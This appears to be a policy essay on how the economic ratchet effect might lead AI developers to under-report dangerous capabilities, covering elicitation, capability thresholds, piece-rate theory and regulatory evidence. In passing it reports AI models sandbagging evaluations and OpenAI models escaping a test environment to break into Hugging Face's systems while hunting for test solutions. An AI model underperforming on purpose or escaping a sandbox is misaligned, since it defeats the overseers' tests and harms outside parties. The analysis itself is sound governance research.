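# The ratchet effect and the under-reporting of dangerous AI capabilities

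## Dangerous-capability tests, safety thresholds and the piece-rate problem

In economics, the ratchet effect is the tendency of workers and firms to hide what they can do when good performance leads to tougher terms later. The textbook case is a factory that pays a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit a worker makes. This should encourage workers to go as fast as they can, but managers tended to cut the rate when they saw a worker earning a lot, so his coworkers slowed down.

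Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", described "soldiering", the American word for deliberately working slowly, in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), largely in passages from a paper he had given in 1903. By his account, employers decided the most that each class of employee should earn in a day, and every worker soon learned the figure. Workers also learned that an employer who became convinced they could do more would sooner or later make them do it for little or no extra pay. After two or three cuts in his rate, a worker was likely to resolve that there would be no more "if soldiering can prevent it". Taylor thought the purpose of most soldiering was to keep employers ignorant of how fast the work could go. He also saw men hold down the output of their machines even where higher output would have taken no more effort, so laziness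 is an unlikely explanation in those cases.

Taylor wrote as a manager and called this deceit. Writers more sympathetic to the workers reported the same behaviour but blamed the employers. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) quotes one of them, Clawson, who said piecework never ran as advertised because employers "always cut the price". The sociologist Donald Roy spent 11 months as a machinist in a steel mill in the 1940s. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) describes what he and later observers found there and elsewhere, including "quota restriction", in which men worked slowly and lost pay so that the rate would stay favourable. Roy considered this rational, though he also saw men slow down when they could safely have earned more.

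An invented example shows why it can be rational for a worker to hold back output. Suppose he gets 10 cents a piece. At a comfortable pace he makes 100 pieces a day and earns $10, which is also what management thinks his job should pay. He could make 125, but he would want $1 a day to make up for the extra effort. At full speed he earns $12.50, or $11.50 after subtracting that $1, so he is $1.50 a day better off. After a week, management has seen what he can do and cuts the rate to 8 cents. His 125 pieces now earn him $10, or $9 after effort. Going back to 100 pieces would earn him only $8, so he keeps up the pace, and he is $1 a day worse off than if he had never shown his speed. Before the end of the third week, he has lost more than he gained in the first.

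If management had promised to keep the rate at 10 cents and he had believed it, he would have worked at full speed from the start. The factory would have had 25 more pieces a day at a price it was already willing to pay.

Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, observe that workers who expect rate cuts hold back good new ideas as well as effort. Withholding ideas is closer to the problem that AI raises than withholding effort is.

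The shop-floor observation is old, but the formal theory dates from the 1980s. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied a central planner who sets a firm's incentive scheme, watches the results, and then revises the scheme. Because the planner cannot commit in advance to how it will revise the scheme, the firm has reason to underproduce to avoid a more demanding one later. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont extended the analysis to regulated firms, and others have applied it to environmental rules. Cardella and Depew note that a firm may be slow to develop cleaner technology for fear of stricter regulation afterwards. An AI developer would also face stricter rules instead of lower pay.

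### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much risk the model adds for a particular actor, given the tools that actor already has. Showing that the model can perform an impressive task is not enough for a good evaluation.

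The guide's biological examples show how much results can depend on the choice of test. In one study, non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial tested mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multi-stage work. Both results can be correct, but a developer that relied on the laboratory trial would make its model look much less dangerous than one that relied on the protocol study.

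Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the usual procedure into four steps:

1. Evaluators work out the routes by which the model could cause harm.
2. They design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act itself.
3. They try to get the model to do those tasks.
4. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model or stopping its training until it has dealt with the risk.

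The third step, elicitation, is the effort, tools and methods that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The same model may fail a hacking task when someone just asks it to do the task, but succeed when testers give it software tools, more time and some extra training. Safety training can also hide ability, since a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Barnett and Thiergart warn that if elicitation is poor, evaluators will wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability. They also point out that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. Unlike the machinist, who knew his own top speed and only had to hide it, a developer must spend money to find out what its model can do, and can remain ignorant by not spending it.

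Outside research groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run some of these tests, but developers run many themselves and often rely on private internal ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that this makes it hard for third parties to check whether a model has reached a given level of danger. So a regulator often knows about as much as Taylor's employers, who had "casual and unsystematic observation" and whatever records the men had allowed them to collect.

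### Thresholds, and what it costs to cross one

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions are required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies published at the time, and commitments on elicitation in seven.

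OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

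OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what a developer gives up when it reports that a model may be dangerous. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an autonomous agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company had also stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run, and it wrote of "great cost and delays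 to frontier research".

Only part of that was due to the threshold. In July other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and much of the new security work was a response to that. The measures that clearly followed from the Astra assessment were the strictest security tier for Astra, the paused workloads, and an extra requirement to monitor the model whenever it used tools. These still burdened a product that had not yet earned anything. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

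A developer can also lose sales because of a dangerous capability, apparently even when no written threshold applies to it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that the company restricted general access and set up a programme to help defenders patch their systems. Yet Anterola and colleagues found no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy, which had dropped the category two months before the disclosure.

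### Under-reporting, and two things it is not

Under-reporting here means any practice that makes a model's reported capability lower than its true capability. Developers can withhold a result, make little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of lower capability, or choose not to run the test. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds other methods, including giving outside testers a weaker version of the model or one trained to refuse. It also lists "unlearning", which removes a capability from the model. Unlearning is a debatable example, because the low score is accurate if the developer also removes the capability from the version it sells.

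That work calls all of this "sandbagging" by companies, which is confusing because most AI researchers use the word for a model that scores below its ability without anyone at the company having arranged it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), for example, defines capability sandbagging as deliberate underperformance by the model to avoid the restrictions a high score would trigger. The incentive looks similar in both cases, but who is responsible and what would fix it differ. A developer whose model sandbags may report a low score in good faith, and better testing would help that developer as much as the regulator. Better testing doesn't help if the developer would rather not know what its model can do. The two problems overlap when a developer suspects that its model is holding back and chooses not to investigate.

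The opposite error is inflating benchmark scores. Developers advertise results on tests of programming or mathematics, and a company that wants customers has a motive to make its scores look high, for instance by training on material close to the test questions. The same company may want a high score for writing software and a low one for breaking into it, though the skills overlap heavily. Models can inflate scores too. According to CSIS, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The ratchet effect concerns developers that hide capabilities, so sandbagging models and inflated benchmarks matter here only because they make the hiding harder to detect.

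### The question

A developer that reports a dangerous capability may face two kinds of burden. The fixed threshold cost is the burden of safeguards that existing rules already attach to the threshold. The ratchet cost is the additional burden if the rules become stricter because of what the developer reported. In the factory, the problem came entirely from changes in the rate, which correspond to the ratchet cost. A developer that conceals a result to escape existing safeguards is avoiding a known burden, which can be explained without the ratchet effect.

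The question is whether the prospect of stricter rules leads developers to under-report their models' dangerous capabilities, beyond any hiding that the present rules already encourage, and what would weaken that tendency. Stricter rules are a realistic prospect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document within two weeks of the first Astra announcement. OpenAI was revising its own rules, which made it both the machinist and the manager, and the factory comparison fits better where a government sets the terms. However, company policies do feed into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

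Writing on the AI case is recent and mostly indirect. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when obligations rise with assessed risk, firms will try to reduce their formal exposure instead of the harm, but it contains no ratchet model. Ding formally models laboratories that withhold evidence of danger, but they do so because a warning tells a competitor how far ahead they are, and the competitor speeds up. No published model appears to cover a developer that withholds evidence because its own report would tighten the rules.

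The ratchet effect does not always occur, even in factories. In the Lancashire cotton industry, employers and workers negotiated lists of standard rates, and *When Piece Rates Work* finds that firms there refrained from cutting pay and workers from restricting output. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, produced strong ratchet effects in the laboratory, then nearly eliminated them by introducing competition in the labour market. A theory that predicted only concealment would also not easily explain why OpenAI published its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, when the evidence was still preliminary and the downsides were already clear.

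The Lancashire remedy may also be harder to copy than it looks. A mill owner gave up some profit by leaving the piece rate alone. But if a regulator promised not to change safety rules and then learned that a model could help someone build a weapon, it would have a strong public reason to break the promise, and developers know this in advance.

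## The economic model of the ratchet effect

A machinist who works slowly gives up some pay now to protect his rate later. Economists model the ratchet effect by writing down this tradeoff and asking what an employer would do if he knew that workers were making it. Earlier work on Soviet planning assumed that the planner announces how it will revise its targets and then follows through. Freixas and colleagues dropped this assumption because planners generally do not commit themselves in that way.

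### A planner and a firm

In the model, a planner wants output from a firm whose "true capacity" is either high or low. Only the firm knows which, but the planner knows the odds. The planner pays a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit produced. Each dollar it pays also has a social cost, for instance because the taxes that fund it distort the economy, so the planner doesn't want to pay more than it must.

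A planner who knew the firm's capacity would set the bonus at the social value of one more unit, allowing for the cost of raising the money, and then adjust the lump sum until the firm just broke even. A planner who does not know the capacity has to make the lump sum big enough to keep a low-capacity firm running. A high-capacity firm collects the same lump sum but can make the same output more cheaply, and it keeps the difference. This difference is a rent, meaning a gain that a firm keeps only because others do not know its true ability or costs. The planner can reduce the rent by lowering the bonus, but then gets less output.

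The size of the rent depends on what the planner believes. If high-capacity firms are rare, the planner seldom has to pay the rent, so it has little reason to cut the bonus. A high-capacity firm therefore earns most when the planner is nearly sure that the firm's capacity is low.

When the relationship lasts two periods, a low-capacity firm will only break even in the second whatever it does, so it produces the output that is best for it in the first. A high-capacity firm has two sensible choices. It can produce its own best output, which reveals its capacity and leaves it no rent in the second period, or it can produce exactly what a low-capacity firm would. Any other output would also reveal its capacity, and would earn it less in the first period than its own best output.

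A high-capacity firm compares the profit it loses now by hiding its capacity with the rent it would gain later. If the loss is small enough, the firm always hides, and the planner learns nothing from its output. Economists call this pooling, meaning that more and less able parties behave alike. If the loss exceeds the largest rent the firm could hope for, the firm reveals its capacity. For losses in between, it hides some of the time, so low output makes the planner more confident, but not certain, that capacity is low.

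The planner can influence this choice through the first-period bonus. A firm that holds back output loses the bonus on every unit it doesn't make, so in the usual case a higher bonus makes holding back more expensive. For that case, Freixas and colleagues proved that the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the one the planner would choose if there were no second period. It may be higher, because paying more at first helps the planner learn what the firm can do.

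Sometimes the bonus needed to make firms reveal their capacity is too high to be worth paying. In Freixas and colleagues' example, production costs rise with the square of output, and a formula gives the bonus needed to make every high-capacity firm reveal itself. Suppose a high-capacity firm makes 125 units for every 100 that a low-capacity firm makes at the same bonus, and the firm values the next period at 0.9 of the current one. The necessary bonus is then about 2.1 times the social value of a unit. At that level, the planner does better to let the firm hide its capacity. The information would also be worth less to the planner because the two kinds of firm are fairly similar.

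The planner can also set harsher first-period terms, under which a low-capacity firm will not operate at all. A high-capacity firm could then hide only by shutting down too, which costs it more than producing a bit less. Freixas and colleagues found cases where the planner does best by eliminating these low-capacity "lame ducks", even though it would want both kinds of firm to produce if there were only one period.

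### Laffont and Tirole's regulated firm

With only two possible capacities, a large enough bonus can separate the firms. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allowed a firm's efficiency to take any value in a range, so that every firm has others just above and just below it. They also changed the setting to a regulator and a firm that must carry out a project in each of two periods. The project's cost in each period is

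cost = type − effort.

The firm's type is what the project would cost if the manager made no effort to reduce the cost, so a higher type means a less efficient firm. The type is the same in both periods, and only the firm knows it. The regulator sees the final cost but cannot tell how much of it is due to type and how much to effort. The regulator reimburses this cost and pays the firm an additional amount.

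Effort has a private cost to the manager, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. Effort is efficient when the last unit costs the manager as much as it saves on the project. A regulator who knew the firm's type would ask for the project cost that results from efficient effort and pay only enough to compensate for that effort. The firm would accept and earn no rent.

When the regulator does not know the firm's type, an efficient firm can match the project cost of a less efficient one while doing less work. Any payment that keeps the less efficient firm in business therefore leaves the efficient one a rent. With only one period, the regulator does best to accept some rent and offer a scheme that rewards lower costs slightly less than full efficiency would require. Under a common assumption about how types are distributed, each type then chooses a different cost, so the regulator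 could work out the firm's type from its accounts. The firm doesn't mind, because the regulator has no later chance to use this information.

Adding a second period changes the firm's calculation. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Laffont and Tirole. Let the private cost of effort be half the square of effort, so that efficient effort is 1 and costs the manager 0.50. In the first period the firm keeps every unit of cost it saves, so it would choose an effort of 1 if there were no second period.

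Suppose instead that the firm imitates one whose type is 0.2 higher. It needs an effort of only 0.8 to reach that firm's cost, so the manager's cost of effort is 0.32. Its pay falls by 0.20 and its cost of effort by 0.18, so it loses 0.02 overall.

Next period the regulator believes that the firm is 0.2 less efficient than it is. It sets a cost target that such a firm could reach with an effort of 1, and pays 0.50 to compensate for that effort. The firm again needs an effort of only 0.8, which costs it 0.32, and keeps the remaining 0.18. If it had been honest, it would have kept nothing. So the firm hides its efficiency if 0.18 next period is worth more to it than 0.02 now, which is true if it values next period at more than about 0.11 of this one. Few firms discount the future heavily enough to choose honesty.

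Imitating a closer neighbour tempts the firm even if it is more impatient than that:

| How much less efficient the firm pretends to be | Loss now | Gain next period | Hides if it values next period at more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.01 |

As the pretence gets smaller, the loss shrinks with its square (a second-order effect), because an honest firm is at the top of its first-period profit curve, where the curve is almost flat. The gain shrinks only in proportion to the pretence (a first-order effect), so for a small enough pretence it exceeds the loss, however little the firm cares about the future.

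### Why a reward for honesty does not work

The regulator could pay the firm to be honest. In the example, a firm that values the next period 0.9 times as much as this one gains 0.142 by hiding that it can reach the lower cost, so a first-period reward of 0.15 for reaching it would make honesty more profitable.

But the reward would also attract the firm that is 0.2 less efficient. To claim it, that firm would have to raise its effort from 1 to 1.2, which would increase its cost of effort from 0.50 to 0.72. In return it would get 0.20 for the extra cost saving and 0.15 for its supposed honesty, and so come out 0.13 ahead. The next period, when the regulator asked it to be as efficient as it had seemed, it could quit and lose nothing, since it would have earned no rent in that period anyway.

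Laffont and Tirole proved that every other first-period scheme also fails to separate a continuum of types. If some scheme did separate them, each firm would choose a different cost, the regulator would learn every firm's type, and honest firms would earn nothing in the second period. Take one of these firms, with one neighbour slightly more efficient and another slightly less.

The scheme must not let a firm gain by copying the next more efficient firm. A firm that did so and then quit would earn zero in the second period, the same as if it had been honest. First-period earnings alone must therefore make copying unprofitable, so the scheme must not reward the firm for slightly lowering its cost.

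The firm must also not gain by imitating a slightly less efficient firm. Imitation would earn it a rent next period proportional to the difference in their efficiency, so the scheme's penalty for a small move towards higher cost must be at least the present value of that rent.

The two requirements contradict each other. If a very small step towards higher cost lowers first-period profit, an equally small step towards lower cost raises it by about the same amount, which the first requirement forbids. A kink in the scheme could avoid this for a particular firm, but Laffont and Tirole showed that costs must rise and payments fall steadily from the most efficient type to the least, which rules out kinks for almost all types.

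The firm's freedom to leave matters a great deal in this model. In many other models of signalling, someone who exaggerates his ability later suffers a loss that balances what he could gain by understating it. Here, as Laffont and Tirole point out, a firm that has exaggerated can quit to avoid the loss, so the loss and the gain do not balance for any type of firm.

The proof also depends on having firms arbitrarily close to each other in efficiency. With a finite number of types, the regulator can separate them, but only by setting their cost levels far apart, and the required gap becomes impractically large as the number of types grows. A related result applies when the firms sort themselves into ordered groups, each with its own cost level. With the effort costs of the example and the next period valued at 0.9 times the current one, any two of those levels must be at least 0.9 apart. Efficient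 effort reduces cost by only 1, which leaves little room for more than a couple of groups near the efficient cost.

### Living with pooling

Since the regulator cannot learn every firm's type, it has to decide how much is worth learning. Laffont and Tirole studied the case where the regulator already has a good idea of the firm's efficiency. They found that the regulator can hardly do better than to set one cost target that all types meet. The only possible exception is an intricate arrangement in which types switch back and forth between cost levels without end, and even then firms of very different efficiency often choose the same cost. They could not prove that the single target is always best. In an earlier version, *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985), they argued that regulators would probably prefer it in practice because the intricate arrangement requires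 very precise knowledge of the situation.

With the example's effort costs and evenly spread types, average effort in the first period under a single target is the same as it would be if the regulator could bind itself. Efficient firms meet the target easily and do less than they should, while the least efficient have to work even harder than they would if the regulator knew everything about them. The waste comes from how the work is divided among firms. The regulator also begins the second period knowing no more than it did at the start.

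Laffont and Tirole concluded that agents in such relationships can only be given "low-powered" incentives, meaning payments that do not depend much on performance. They also found that a single target for everyone still beats any scheme that separates the types when a firm's efficiency can change slightly between the periods.

The model describes a firm that has more to gain from hiding its efficiency than from being known for it. Laffont and Tirole note that a worker may instead try to prove that he is efficient if his pay depends on employers competing for him.

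### What a binding promise would change

The difficulty disappears if the regulator has commitment, the ability to bind itself not to change the terms after learning more. In the example, a firm that trusted the regulator to keep paying it one for one would lose 0.02 by hiding in the first period and gain nothing in the second, so it would be honest.

Laffont and Tirole found that a regulator with this ability would offer the best one-period scheme twice. The 1985 version gives the reasoning. If the regulator and the firm discount the future equally, both would value any plan that differs between the two periods as much as a lottery between its two halves, with the odds matching the weight they give each period. But because extra effort becomes steadily more costly, they can do at least as well by using the average of the two halves in both periods. No plan can therefore beat repeating the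 best one-period scheme.

This result assumes that the firm's type does not change. If the firm had a new, unrelated type each period, a regulator with commitment would choose a different plan, but being able to commit still could not make it worse off. As Freixas and colleagues point out, the regulator can always promise to do exactly what it would have done without a promise.

The regulator will later want to break its promise. By the second period, it knows which firms are efficient and is paying them rents funded by taxes that hurt the economy. It could stop paying these rents without making the firms less efficient in that period.

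Laffont and Tirole considered it reasonable to assume that in many cases nothing prevents the regulator from using what it has learned about the firm. Their main example is a change of government, since one administration cannot bind the next. A regulator that may be replaced probably also cares less about the future than the firm does, so it is less willing to pay now for information that its successors will use, which makes pooling even more likely. Private contracts leave some decisions to the discretion of one party, because they are expensive to write and nobody can foresee every circumstance. That party can then use whatever it has learned. Laffont and Tirole had in mind new tasks and technologies that nobody could describe in advance.

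Freixas and colleagues add that a planner may learn about the firm from more than its output, for example from inside information about effort. A binding promise would then have to specify terms for everything the planner might find out. This makes commitment harder, and less attractive to a planner who expects to learn a lot.

A regulator that cannot commit to fixed rules might still obtain honest information by limiting how it may change them. Laffont and Tirole cite work by David Baron and David Besanko on regulators who can revise the terms but must remain "fair" to the firm. With that limited commitment, the regulator can separate all types of firm in the first period, although it does not always want to.

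### Piece rates again

Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, applied the same ideas to the factory and asked whether a better pay scheme could have solved the piece-rate problem. In his model, the worker knows something about the job that the firm does not, and the firm cannot see how hard he works. If neither side can commit to its future behaviour, no pay scheme will stop the worker from restricting output.

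Gibbons was responding to Edward Lazear. According to *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2015), Lazear had argued a year before Gibbons that sufficiently strong incentives could overcome the ratchet effect with no loss of efficiency, as long as the worker did not mind risk. Gibbons showed that Lazear had implicitly assumed long-term commitment. Without it, workers cannot trust that the reward will last, and the more productive ones will not put in efficient effort.

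In all these models the worker or firm knows its own ability from the start. Bhaskar and Mailath found that a ratchet can arise even without this knowledge. In their model, neither the employer nor the worker knows how difficult a job is, and both learn from the results. The employer expects the worker to try hard. If the worker secretly shirks and the results are poor, the employer attributes them to the difficulty of the job and offers easier terms next time. The worker knows that he did not try, so shirking has given him private information about the job's difficulty.

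To prevent this, the employer must make pay depend more heavily on results. But results are partly luck, and a worker who dislikes risk has to be paid extra to accept it. Bhaskar and Mailath proved that this problem grows with the length of the relationship, even as both sides learn the truth about the job. The cost of getting the worker to try hard in any given period rises at least in proportion to that length, so in a very long relationship it is never worth making the worker try hard all the time.

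### When the relationship has no end

Two-period models tend to predict that some information comes out in the first period and the rest in the second. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a relationship that can go on forever. In each period a firm offers a worker a choice of contracts, each naming a quality of work and a payment. The worker is either productive or unproductive, and only he knows which. If he rejects every contract, the relationship ends.

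If both sides are impatient, the firm can learn what type of worker it has, either at once or over several periods. It offers one contract for each type, and a productive worker picks the more demanding one with some probability each time until he has revealed his type.

When the firm and the worker are patient, this stops working. A productive worker who passes as unproductive can expect rents in every future period, so the firm would have to pay him a great deal to reveal himself. If it offers that much, an unproductive worker will accept the contract and then leave, which Gerardi and Maestri call "take the money and run". The same strategy defeated the regulator's reward for honesty, but patience makes the problem worse because the reward has to make up for a much longer stream of lost rents.

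As both sides become extremely patient, only two outcomes remain, depending on how likely the firm initially thinks it is that the worker is productive. If that probability is low, the firm offers terms that even an unproductive worker would accept. Both types accept them, and a productive worker hides his ability from the firm for as long as the relationship lasts. If the probability is high, the firm offers terms that only a productive worker would accept, and an unproductive one leaves immediately.

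Suppose the firm could earn 60 a week from a worker it knew was unproductive and 100 from one it knew was productive. If it doesn't know which type it has, offering terms that suit both earns it 60 for certain. Insisting on the demanding terms earns it 100 if the worker is productive and nothing otherwise. The firm should therefore insist when it thinks the chance of a productive worker is above 60 percent, which is the ratio of the two profits.

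A firm that could commit to its future terms would insist on the demanding ones only at some higher probability. Between the two probabilities, it would keep both kinds of worker and give each a suitable contract. Without commitment, it loses the unproductive worker, even though employing him would have been profitable. Productive workers hide their ability only while the firm thinks high ability unlikely. Once the firm thinks it likely enough, workers who really are less able lose the job, because they cannot meet terms designed for productive workers.

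These bleak results depend partly on the rule that a refusal ends the relationship. Gerardi and Maestri also studied a version in which a worker who turns down every offer still gets new ones in the next period. The worker then has good reason to refuse bad terms, because if he accepts them once, the firm will leave him with nothing from then on. A firm that expects refusals has less to gain from tightening the terms. When both sides are patient enough, the firm can earn almost as much as it would with full commitment, although the model also allows many other outcomes.

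## Evidence from workplaces and regulated industries

It is hard to check whether real workers and firms behave as these models predict, because an outsider can see what a worker makes but not what he could have made. Researchers have tried asking workers, setting up artificial workplaces where they know everyone's ability, and looking for sudden improvements in firms' products once a standard is safely fixed.

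### Output restriction on the shop floor

The industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson published a collection of workers' accounts in 1931. Charness and colleagues quote one from a large American tyre plant, where pieceworkers in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day and management immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the job would never pay more than $7 a day, and one of them said they could do much more "but we are careful not to". A woman who had held many kinds of jobs told a similar story, and thought workers restricted their output mostly to protect themselves.

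The drop in earnings from $12 to $7 overstates how much output the tyre workers held back, because the pay per piece also fell. If management had cut the rate by a quarter, for example, a worker would still have had to produce 78 percent of the old output to earn $7. The worker's account doesn't include the new rate, so the actual drop in output is unknown.

Donald Roy, a sociologist who worked as a machinist, published his own study of output restriction in 1952. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) points out that both Mathewson and Roy found workers enforcing low output together and punishing those who broke the norm. They had good reason to, because one fast worker shows management what everyone else could do. If all the workers are holding back, an employer also can't learn much by comparing them.

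These studies are better evidence of why workers held back than of how much. The workers said plainly what they were hiding from management and why, but they may have preferred this explanation to a less flattering one. Cardella and Depew call the workplace evidence ample but anecdotal, and say that output restriction is hard to identify in practice. In 2010, Charness and colleagues knew of only one statistical study of the ratchet effect outside the laboratory. In that study of farm leases, Allen and Lueck found limited evidence of the effect among tenants who paid their rent with a share of the crop.

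### Able workers in the laboratory

Early experiments gave mixed results. According to Charness and colleagues, most players in a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri revealed their ability even when it was against their interest, and the players in charge often failed to use this information. The game was complicated and had no realistic setting, so the players may not have understood it. A year later, David Cooper and others framed a similar game as an interaction between central planners and factory managers, and recruited Chinese managers as well as students. They found a ratchet effect, although the players took some time to learn how revealing their ability would hurt them.

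Charness and colleagues made the game much simpler. They recruited 159 students in France and told them that firms owned food stands on a campus and rented them to workers. One worker in three was able, and only an able worker could profit from high output. Students played the firms and the able workers, while a computer played the less able ones.

Each round had two stages. In the first, which represented one week, the rent was always low and the worker chose high or low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's ability. In the second, which represented two weeks, the firm chose a low or high rent. Less able workers always refused the high rent, so it made sense to charge it only when the worker was probably more able.

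An able worker who chose high output in the first stage earned 35 points. If the firm then charged the high rent, he could earn only 34 more, for a total of 69. Low output earned him 22.5 points in the first stage, but if the firm then took him for a less able worker, he could earn 70 in the second, for a total of 92.5. The firm collected the same first-stage rent either way, so nobody gained the 12.5 points he gave up by hiding his ability.

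The students first played five rounds with no second stage. In the basic version of the experiment, able workers chose high output in 65 of 70 cases in those rounds. After the second stage was added, they chose low output in 171 of 280 cases, or 61 percent.

This average covers workers who behaved very differently. Nine of the 14 able workers nearly always hid their ability once they had got used to the game, four never did, and one seemed to choose almost at random. The four who never hid it made a mistake, because firms raised the rent often enough that hiding was worth about 88 points a round and honesty about 72.

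Charness and colleagues then added competition. In one version each worker could choose between two firms, and in another each firm could choose between two workers.

| Version | Able workers who chose low output | Firms that charged high rent after high output | Firms that charged high rent after low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm per worker | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms per worker | 0% | 30% | 5% |
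| Two workers per firm | 12% | 94% | 46% |

Able workers had nothing to fear from showing what they could do when they had two firms to choose from. Most firms kept the rent low, and when the original firm raised it, the worker nearly always left for the other.

When there were too many workers, firms exploited able workers as much as before, but workers gained less by hiding their ability. Firms turned to the other worker first in 37 percent of cases after low output, compared with 9 percent after high output, so a worker who produced little could no longer count on keeping his stand. Even if he kept it, he often faced the high rent.

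This experiment measured hiding directly, since the experimenters had assigned each worker's ability. It is less useful for estimating how common hiding is in real workplaces, because the basic version had only 14 able workers and the experimenters chose the rents and outputs to make hiding profitable.

### Car emissions

Regulated companies have a reason to hide what they can do if showing that they can meet a standard leads to a stricter one. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied this idea to American car makers. They faced "technology-forcing" rules, meaning that the government demanded cleaner cars before anyone had a cheap way to build them.

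*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) summarises Yao's result on car makers facing a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could achieve. If the car makers decide together how much to spend on research, they will spend too little. A regulator that sees no affordable technology will hesitate to enforce a strict standard, because the cost to society would be too high. If the research succeeds, the regulator has a strong incentive to insist on the standard or tighten it, and the industry loses much of what it gained.

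In Puller's model, this can happen even when the regulator knows everything the firms know. The harm comes from research that a firm decided not to do, so there is no concealed technology for better inspection to uncover.

Yao's paper presents a model, so the evidence that car makers behaved this way comes from history. Manufacturers insisted that they could not meet the standards in the 1970 Clean Air Act, and Ford's executive vice president warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". Amano and Ohashi recount in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* that the Environmental Protection Agency eventually agreed to extend the deadlines. Two months later, a major manufacturer announced that it could meet the standards.

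Amano and Ohashi presume that the industry already had the technology and kept it off the market because selling it would have undermined the lobbying. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove what the company knew when the agency made its decision. Engineers may have been unsure whether a design would work in mass production.

The car makers also seem to have had something like the machinists' norm against working too fast. The US Justice Department accused them of conspiring to restrain competition in developing pollution controls, partly through joint research and an agreement to share patents. They settled with a consent decree. If one company had developed a clean engine on its own, the others would have found it much harder to claim that one was impossible.

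Car makers have also cheated on emissions tests, a different kind of hiding. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping about 480,000 diesel cars with "defeat devices", software that switched off the emissions controls in normal driving. Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025), in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, model this kind of cheating and find that firms spend less on innovation when they expect to cheat. Volkswagen made its cars look cleaner than they were to pass an existing limit, so it was avoiding a fixed threshold cost rather than a ratchet cost.

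### Pollution standards that follow performance

*The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) studies a regulator that requires a firm to cut its pollution by a minimum amount. Only the firm knows how much the cuts cost. The firm also pays a tax on whatever it still emits, so if cuts are cheap enough, it will cut more than the minimum. The regulator can then work out the firm's costs and raise the minimum.

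Suppose that cutting q tonnes a year costs a firm q²/2 dollars and that the tax is $10 a tonne. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Ambec and Coria.) The firm gains most by cutting 10 tonnes, which costs it $50 and saves it $100 in tax. If it cuts only the 8 tonnes that the standard requires, it gains $48 instead of $50.

Now suppose each tonne cut is worth $15 to society. If the regulator sees the firm cut 10 tonnes, it can infer the firm's costs and will raise the standard to 15 tonnes, which leaves the firm $37.50 ahead a year. If the firm cuts just 8 tonnes, the regulator thinks the firm's costs are probably higher and raises the standard to 11, which leaves the firm $49.50 ahead a year. The firm therefore gives up $2 in the first year and gains $12 in every later year.

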